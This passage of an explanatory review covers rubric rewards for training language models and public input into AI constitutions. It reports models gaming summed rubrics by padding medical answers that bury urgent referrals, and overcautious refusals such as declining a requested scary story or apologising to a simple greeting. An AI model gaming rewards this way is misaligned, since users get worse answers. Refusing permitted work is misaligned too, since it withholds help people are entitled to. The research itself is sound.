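| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

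Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped. Sorting the same criteria into a few groups, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In the last row, a language model also rewrote each group as a single description and added a failure clause. This clause cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

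The mark for the whole list and a version that gave partial credit within each group both did as well as the rewritten groups. The evidence against marking each criterion separately and summing the marks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Even with groups, the program adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the total. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the best rubric reward, but lowered scores on multiple-choice medicine and science tests.

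Summing isn't always harmful. Appropriateness also fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but it rose by 16 in writing. On a test of research questions, where the goal is a broad answer, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups scored 61.1.

### Credit without its precondition

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets others. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false credit" in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* for points or penalties that a sum includes even though their precondition isn't met.

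Their remedy, published in June 2026, is a dependency graph. Before training, a language model reads the rubric and draws arrows from each precondition to the criteria that depend on it. During training, a program lowers the mark for a criterion if its preconditions look doubtful:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \bigl(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr).$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's mark for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and $q_i$ is the adjusted mark. The product runs over the criterion's preconditions $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the mark that remains if precondition $j$ fails completely. Lv and colleagues set this share to 0.6 for weak preconditions, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for those that determine whether the criterion applies.

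For example, suppose an answer gets 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong precondition. Its adjusted mark for evidence is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) \approx 0.25$. If its mark for accuracy were 0.9, the adjusted mark for evidence would be about 0.83. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted marks.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Replacing a plain sum with the graph raised one model's average score from 66.4 to 72.6 and the other's from 66.6 to 73.9. When they rearranged the graph's arrows at random, the score on the medical test fell slightly below the plain sum's, so the benefit came from having the right dependencies. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people chose the graph's answer 73 percent of the time, excluding ties.

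Writing each precondition into the criteria that depend on it, and then summing as usual, gave a little over half of this improvement. This method needs no new software, but the judge has to assess two things at once.

### Withholding the reward

A blunter remedy is a gate, which gives no reward unless an answer meets the essential criteria. In May 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues used one to train a model that answers questions about images (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*). Their reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it is the usual weighted sum. In the fever example, the long answer would get 0 and the short one would still get 0.52.

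Yu and colleagues compared their method with the standard one, which checks only the final answer. Across 15 tests, the untrained model averaged 73.5. The standard method raised this to 76.4–77.4, depending on the training data, and theirs raised it to 77.7–78.2. But the two methods also differ in how many criteria they use and how they check them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

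Studies that do compare gates with sums are less encouraging. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, tested a veto rule and a rule that gives most weight to the answer's weakest criterion. For all three models they trained, both rules did worse on average than plain weighted sums. Their own method keeps the sum but changes the weights during training. If the best current answers score 90 percent on one criterion and 50 percent on another, the method multiplies the criteria's weights by about 0.01 and 0.25, so that improving on the second raises the reward more.

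This table compares the remedies with a plain sum in three of the studies. The scores come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Study and model | Weighted sum | Strict rule | Softer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 (gates between criteria) | 72.6 (dependency graph) |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 53.7 (veto) | 60.0 (changing weights) |
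| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 34.9 (groups that must all hold) | 36.7 (one mark for the whole list) |

Strict rules have two weaknesses as training signals. First, the model learns only from differences between its responses to the same prompt, so if they all fail the gate and get 0, it learns nothing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria into one group gave every response the same reward about two-thirds of the time. Second, the judge's errors add up. If a judge correctly recognizes that a response meets a criterion 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all ten criteria will pass only about 60 percent of the time.

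The groups in the last row of the table may have avoided the second problem, because the judge read all the criteria in a group together and gave one verdict. That study also used a measure designed to detect answers that cover many points but get the main decision wrong. On this evidence, small groups with a single verdict, or a graph where the dependencies are known, look better than a gate on the whole reward.

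### When a virtue becomes a fault

"Every essential criterion must hold" is not an additive rule, but meeting a criterion never makes a response worse under it. A true reversal is different, because something good in one context becomes bad in another. The example of confidence and correctness shows how the rules differ:

| Response | Sum | Gate on correctness | Conditional criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
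| Right and confident | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right and hesitant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum gives 2 points for correctness and 1 for confidence. The gate cancels the point for confidence if the answer is wrong. Strictly speaking, this already makes the preferences non-separable, because confidence doesn't matter when the answer is wrong. A confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one only in the last column.

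If meeting a criterion never makes a response worse, a response that meets every criterion gets the top score under both the sum and the gate. The choice between them matters because models can't always meet every criterion, just as the town couldn't afford every project. With a true reversal, where meeting a criterion makes some responses worse, the best response can be one that doesn't meet that criterion. For example, a model that can't work out the right answer should hesitate, but a reward that always favors confidence will teach it not to.

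The padded medical answers probably involve a reversal too. Each extra piece of advice may be useful on its own, but together they make the referral hard to find. A gate on the referral wouldn't prevent this, because the answer still contains the referral. The rubric needs a condition such as "and nothing less urgent comes first", which the failure clauses are meant to supply.

A developer can write a condition into the text of a criterion, as in "if the answer is uncertain, it says so". A dependency graph can also represent some reversals. Suppose giving medical advice adds 1 point and leaving out a necessary caution subtracts 2, but the penalty applies only if the response gives advice. Careful advice then scores 1, no advice scores 0 and careless advice scores −1. Meeting a precondition can therefore lower the reward, although Lv and colleagues describe the relations in their graphs as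 monotone. They do so because an unmet precondition can only shrink the contribution of a later criterion, but shrinking a penalty raises the total.

When the reversal depends on the prompt, the developer can use different criteria for different prompts. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a simple rule for training AI agents, systems that use tools such as web search. The rule rewards the agent for calling a tool on a harmless task, but only for refusing and calling no tools on a harmful one. This works because the training data label each task as harmless or harmful. Confidence is harder to handle because whether it is a virtue depends on the response itself.

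### Errors in the judge's marks

A reward can also rank responses wrongly because the judge marks them badly, even when the criteria don't interact at all. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score for how confident they are that a response meets it. They define a criterion's reward gain as

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k=1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k=0],$$

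where $D_k$ is the judge's score, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A judge may be far more decisive about some criteria than others, so criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence.

Suppose one response meets two criteria that each add 4 points to its total, and another meets one criterion that adds 10. The second response scores higher, 10 to 8, even though all three criteria have the same weight and the first response meets more of them.

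With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores put 99.0 percent of pairs in the right order when the differences in gain favored the better response, but only 86.4 percent when they favored the worse one. Limiting extreme scores worked better than rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. When Fan and colleagues rescaled them using the true answers, the share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnified its random errors.

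This study defines the better response as the one that meets more criteria, so it assumes that the criteria don't interact and can't test whether they do. The two problems are separate. A judge that never made a mistake would always rank the response that meets more criteria first in Fan and colleagues' test, but it would still give the long answer about the baby's fever 0.70 and the short one 0.52.

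### What separate feedback is good for

Despite these problems, separate scores direct a judge's attention and show why a response got the mark it did, and they can work well in training. Loye and colleagues trained agents with separate criteria for which tools they called, what they sent to those tools, what they told the user and how helpful they were. A program checks every criterion except refusals, which a language model judges.

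Their training reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the simple rule about calling tools. The model's score on a test of ordinary tool use fell slightly, from 83.7 to 79.5. For a larger model, the advantage over the rule was much smaller, with a risk score of 24.8 percent for their training and 26.4 percent for the rule.

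Earlier work on robots suggested that learning about one feature at a time can help. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. Someone who pushes the arm closer to a table may accidentally tilt the cup it is carrying. A robot that learns from every change will conclude that the person wants the cup tilted. The researchers instead had the robot assume that each push was meant to correct only the feature it changed most.

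Twelve participants tried both methods. When the cup's angle and its height above the table were both wrong, learning about one feature at a time brought the robot closer to the correct goal. When only the height was wrong, this method led to a better final angle but a worse final height. In both tasks, the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction with this method. The experiment shows that the method can filter out accidental feedback. It doesn't test the method on preferences that interact, because the researchers chose the correct goal themselves, as a weighted sum of features.

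Interpreting corrections one at a time can also mislead a robot. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot carrying a grocery bag between two arms. A person can move only one of the robot's arms at a time. They first push one arm away from an obstacle, which squeezes the bag between the arms, and then adjust the other. A robot that interprets the first push on its own will learn that the person wants the bag squeezed. In experiments with people, a robot that considered the whole sequence learned their goals better than one that treated each correction separately or one that looked only at the final path.

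*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) proposed a theory that lets people compare options on each criterion without adding up the results. In the paper's example, 60 percent of people prefer a comfortable driving style to a fast one. If a car switches at random between the two, the usual theory predicts that it will win 45 percent of comparisons with the comfortable style. This is the average of 50 percent, for the comfortable style against itself, and 40 percent, for the fast style against the comfortable one. But most people might prefer the mixture to either style alone, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

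The developer therefore specifies which combinations of results are acceptable, such as winning at least 40 percent of comparisons on each criterion. An algorithm then finds the mixture that comes closest to this target against every rival. Bhatia and colleagues proved that this method can reproduce the winner under any weighted sum, and that it can also pick winners that no weighted sum would. A minimum for each criterion serves much the same purpose as the gates in later rubric rewards.

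They tested the idea with simulated self-driving cars. Fifty people compared five driving styles on criteria such as speed and collision risk, and the same style scored highest under all nine weighted sums the researchers tried. A second group of 41 people then compared that style with two mixtures, each based on a different target. One mixture got 66 percent of the choices against it, and the other got only 29 percent. The first mixture's win would be fairly unlikely by chance in a single test ($p = 0.03$), but it is weaker evidence because the researchers tested two mixtures. The outcome also depended heavily on the choice of target.

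Later work combined judgments of whole options with questions about their parts. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people choose between two mushrooms and also say which size or color they preferred and which features had mattered. They also tried this with flights described in words. With the extra answers, the learner needed fewer comparisons, without significantly increasing people's effort.

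The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. It swaps the two options' values for that feature and treats the new pair as if the person had made the same choice. This can produce false preferences when features interact. The first voter in the pool example prefers the pool alone to the court alone. If this voter explains the choice by saying only that they like pools, the method will swap the court between the two options and record a preference for both projects over neither, when the voter actually prefers neither. Peng and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum, and acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features at all. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about a ball's size or bounce in general.

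In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people about single features but show them the context. Their robot needs to stay away from a stove only when the stove is hot. The robot shows a person two complete situations and asks which better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that they are equally good. From these answers, the robot learns to adjust the feature for its context. It then needs only a few ordinary comparisons to learn how the person trades one adjusted feature against another.

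With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and 12 people used it to teach a robot their own preferences. In the simulations, the true reward was a weighted sum of the adjusted features, so the tenfold reduction may not extend to people whose preferences don't take that form.

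## Choosing an AI's principles one by one

A rubric usually covers a single prompt, but developers also need principles that apply to every prompt. Some have asked the public to help choose these principles. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle from the list. Developers then train a reward model on many of these choices instead of on choices made by people.

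### A constitution from a thousand people

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

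A program then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement's score is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This gave a cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff.

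The score stops a large group from imposing a statement on a small one. It removed two conflicting statements, one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. But it can't detect a conflict between two statements that nearly everyone likes. For example, under the final list of 75 principles, the model should give "clear and concise answers" and also information that "reflects all sides of a situation". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

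They also merged overlapping statements, such as three about racism and sexism that became one principle. Without merging, an idea that appeared in three principles would have had about three times the influence on training. Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, questions whether merging them was right, since keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. The merging was incomplete, as at least seven of the 75 principles are still about honesty, truth or facts.

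Rewording the statements for training worsened the problem of unstated baselines. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which turns a minimum standard into something to maximize. When the researchers asked the trained model, whose principles included "Choose the response that is least scary", for a very scary story about death, it declined. A model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. People who don't want a chatbot to be scary are probably thinking of ordinary conversations. Whether they want a scary response depends on what the user asked for, which the principle leaves out.

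The balance between principles mattered more than the team expected. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses, because the training data rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, a decision that the public votes couldn't inform.

### Two popular principles and an unpopular pair

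Suppose participants vote on two statements, "The AI should always give an answer" and "The AI should sound confident". A chatbot that follows only the first will offer a tentative guess when it doesn't know something. One that follows only the second will decline to answer when it doesn't know, and otherwise speak plainly. One that follows both will present its guesses as facts. The table shows how people in each of two opinion groups might score the possibilities:

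| Share of each group | Neither | Always answers | Sounds confident | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 percent | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If participants judge each statement as a change to a chatbot that follows neither, 90 percent of each group will agree with it. Each statement then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both enter the constitution. But everyone, including the people who voted for both, would rather have neither principle than both. As with the roommates' shopping list, collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the problem.

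There is no evidence that the public constitution contains a pair of principles that bad. The model trained on it did as well in language and mathematics as the model trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. These results suggest that conflicts between the principles didn't do much general damage, but they don't show whether the participants would have approved the finished list or the model's behavior.

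### Judging responses instead of principles

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged AI responses instead of principles. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A language model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

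People who rank whole responses can consider how a response's features combine. The difficulty arises when someone turns the rankings into general rules. Researchers drafted some of the proposed rules and a language model drafted others, but OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants. It also acknowledges that people judged behavior without weighing one principle against another, so they might, for example, have judged erotica without considering children's safety.

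Some of the missing considerations involve the combined effect of many conversations. A persuasive political answer may seem harmless to someone judging one response, but a model that gives targeted political messages to millions of people could do harm. OpenAI considered risks of this kind in its internal reviews because its data couldn't show them. The language model proposed many of the same rules whether the automated process had it read conversations in large batches or one at a time. But both versions of the process started from judgments of single prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they accounted for interactions between conversations.

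Two proposals from 2026 would give the public more than one chance to respond. *Living constitutions* (2026) recommends drafting, testing and refining a constitution in repeated rounds, and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) suggests, among other possibilities, public bodies that interpret principles through concrete cases. Both ideas would let people see what happens when two principles conflict. But the labels alone wouldn't reveal such conflicts. In the example above, "always answers" and "sounds confident" could each be marked as settled, because people hardly disagree about either.

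### Whole constitutions and single principles

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether people judge a constitution as the sum of its principles. It compares two lists of ten principles. An existing method produced the first list by having a language model guess the principles behind people's choices between responses. This list is almost entirely about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", and doesn't mention accuracy or harm. The paper's own method used the reasons people had written for their choices, as well as general statements about how AI should behave, and produced a list that also covers accuracy, harm and bias.

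Bell and colleagues offer a good explanation for the style list's omissions. If a model already follows a principle, that principle will rarely decide which of its responses people prefer. When both responses are acceptably safe, people's choices between them can't show how much they value safety. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the reasons people gave for their choices, but in 11.5 percent of the general statements.

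The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to two surveys. In one, 51 people saw both lists and said which they preferred. In the other, 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each list, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Broader list | Style list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the whole list personally | 41 people | 10 people |
| Preferred the whole list for governing AI | 40 people | 10 people |
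| Average personal agreement with single principles | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Average agreement that single principles suit governing AI | 4.39 | 4.44 |

The differences in the last two rows favor the list that most people rejected, but they aren't statistically significant. Factuality was the most common reason for preferring a list, appearing in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preferences. Yet "Consistently offer factual and accurate information" ranked only tenth of the 20 principles when people rated them separately.

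Bell and colleagues conclude that constitutions are more than the sum of their parts, but people with additive preferences could produce the same results. Suppose a person values accuracy at 10 points and clear structure at 2. They might strongly agree with both and give each a 5, then choose the list that includes accuracy because they value accuracy more. The survey of single principles measured whether people agreed with a principle, not how much it mattered to them.

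The ratings were also too high and too few to separate the principles well. With averages around 4.5 out of 5, an important principle had little room to stand out. Each principle received about 15 ratings, and the margin of error for the factuality principle was 0.4 points, wide enough to include the top-ranked principle's score. The ranking also averaged ratings on nine questions, including how clear and how feasible each principle was. Factuality got its lowest mark, 3.77, for clarity, but a person can find "accurate" hard to define and still care about it more than any other principle on the list.

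Different people answered the two surveys, so the experiment can't show that any one person's answers changed. But people were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 41 to 10. More likely, seeing the lists side by side helped people notice what the style list lacked, much as seeing two dictionaries together helped people judge the number of entries. One participant preferred the broader list because only that list addressed false or harmful information. Someone rating "Maintain clear, focused structure and readability" on its own couldn't know that the rest of the list never mentioned accuracy.

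The principles probably did interact somewhat. Several principles on the style list are nearly the same, and a second principle in favor of detailed answers adds little to the first. Ten good principles that overlap can therefore be worth less together than the sum of their separate ratings. But overlap can make a principle less valuable without making anyone reject it, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences are non-separable. Researchers could test for non-separability by asking the same people whether they would add a given principle to each of several different lists.

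Whatever the cause, the result shows a risk in selecting principles by approval. Nearly all 20 principles were popular, and their ratings did not indicate which list people would choose. The choice of list also affected behavior. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad responses. The model trained on the style list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of its responses, compared with 11 percent for the other model.

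### Principles as voters

A list of principles still needs a rule for combining them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. People would rank an AI system's responses and justify each ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately, then to combine those ratings into an overall score.

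This assumes that a response can be rated for honesty, say, without considering the other principles. The ratings don't have to add up, because the system learns how to combine them from people's overall rankings. In principle, it could learn that confidence is good in an accurate response and bad in an inaccurate one. A majority vote among the principles couldn't represent this, since confidence would always count in favor of the more confident response.

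When principles act as voters, overlap between them is also a problem. Elections normally give every voter equal weight, so three versions of "be honest" would get three votes. Conitzer and colleagues point out that equal weight may be inappropriate for human evaluators who influence each other, because their opinions aren't independent. The same argument applies to principles that repeat each other.

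### Reconstructing choices from a list

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much the combining rule matters. They had language models propose principles to explain people's past choices between responses. A model then recorded which response each principle favored, if either, and several rules used the principles to predict choices that hadn't been used to find them. The table shows the percentage of choices each rule predicted correctly, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models, before and after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles:

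| Rule | Original principles | Refined principles | Can one principle reverse another's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole list | 64.5 | 65.5 | yes, but the rule is hidden |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | no |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 | no |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | yes |
| Many trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 | yes |

The language model and the majority vote made the same prediction only 73 percent of the time with the original principles and 78 percent with the refined ones. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution isn't a complete decision rule. The language model determines which principles matter and how to resolve conflicts between them, so some of its success comes from the model rather than the list.

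Some of this disagreement would remain even if the principles didn't interact, because the principles are vaguely worded and models apply them inconsistently. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same response only about 73 percent of the time. Even the same model, asked again, repeated its choice only about 80 percent of the time.

The table shows little sign of strong interactions. A single decision tree can let one principle's effect depend on another, but it did worse than a majority vote. This is weak evidence against interactions, because trees are very inefficient at counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 leaves (the ends of its branches) to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles. Combining many trees avoids most of this problem, but with the refined principles it only matched the majority vote. Each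 rule still got more than a third of the choices wrong, and interactions may matter in those choices or in principles that the models never proposed.

Clifford and colleagues suggest using unstable predictions to find principles that are vague or that need a rule for trade-offs. A developer could show the people who chose the principles the cases where a majority vote and a language model disagree. Those people could then focus on the few conflicts that affect the outcome instead of comparing every possible list.
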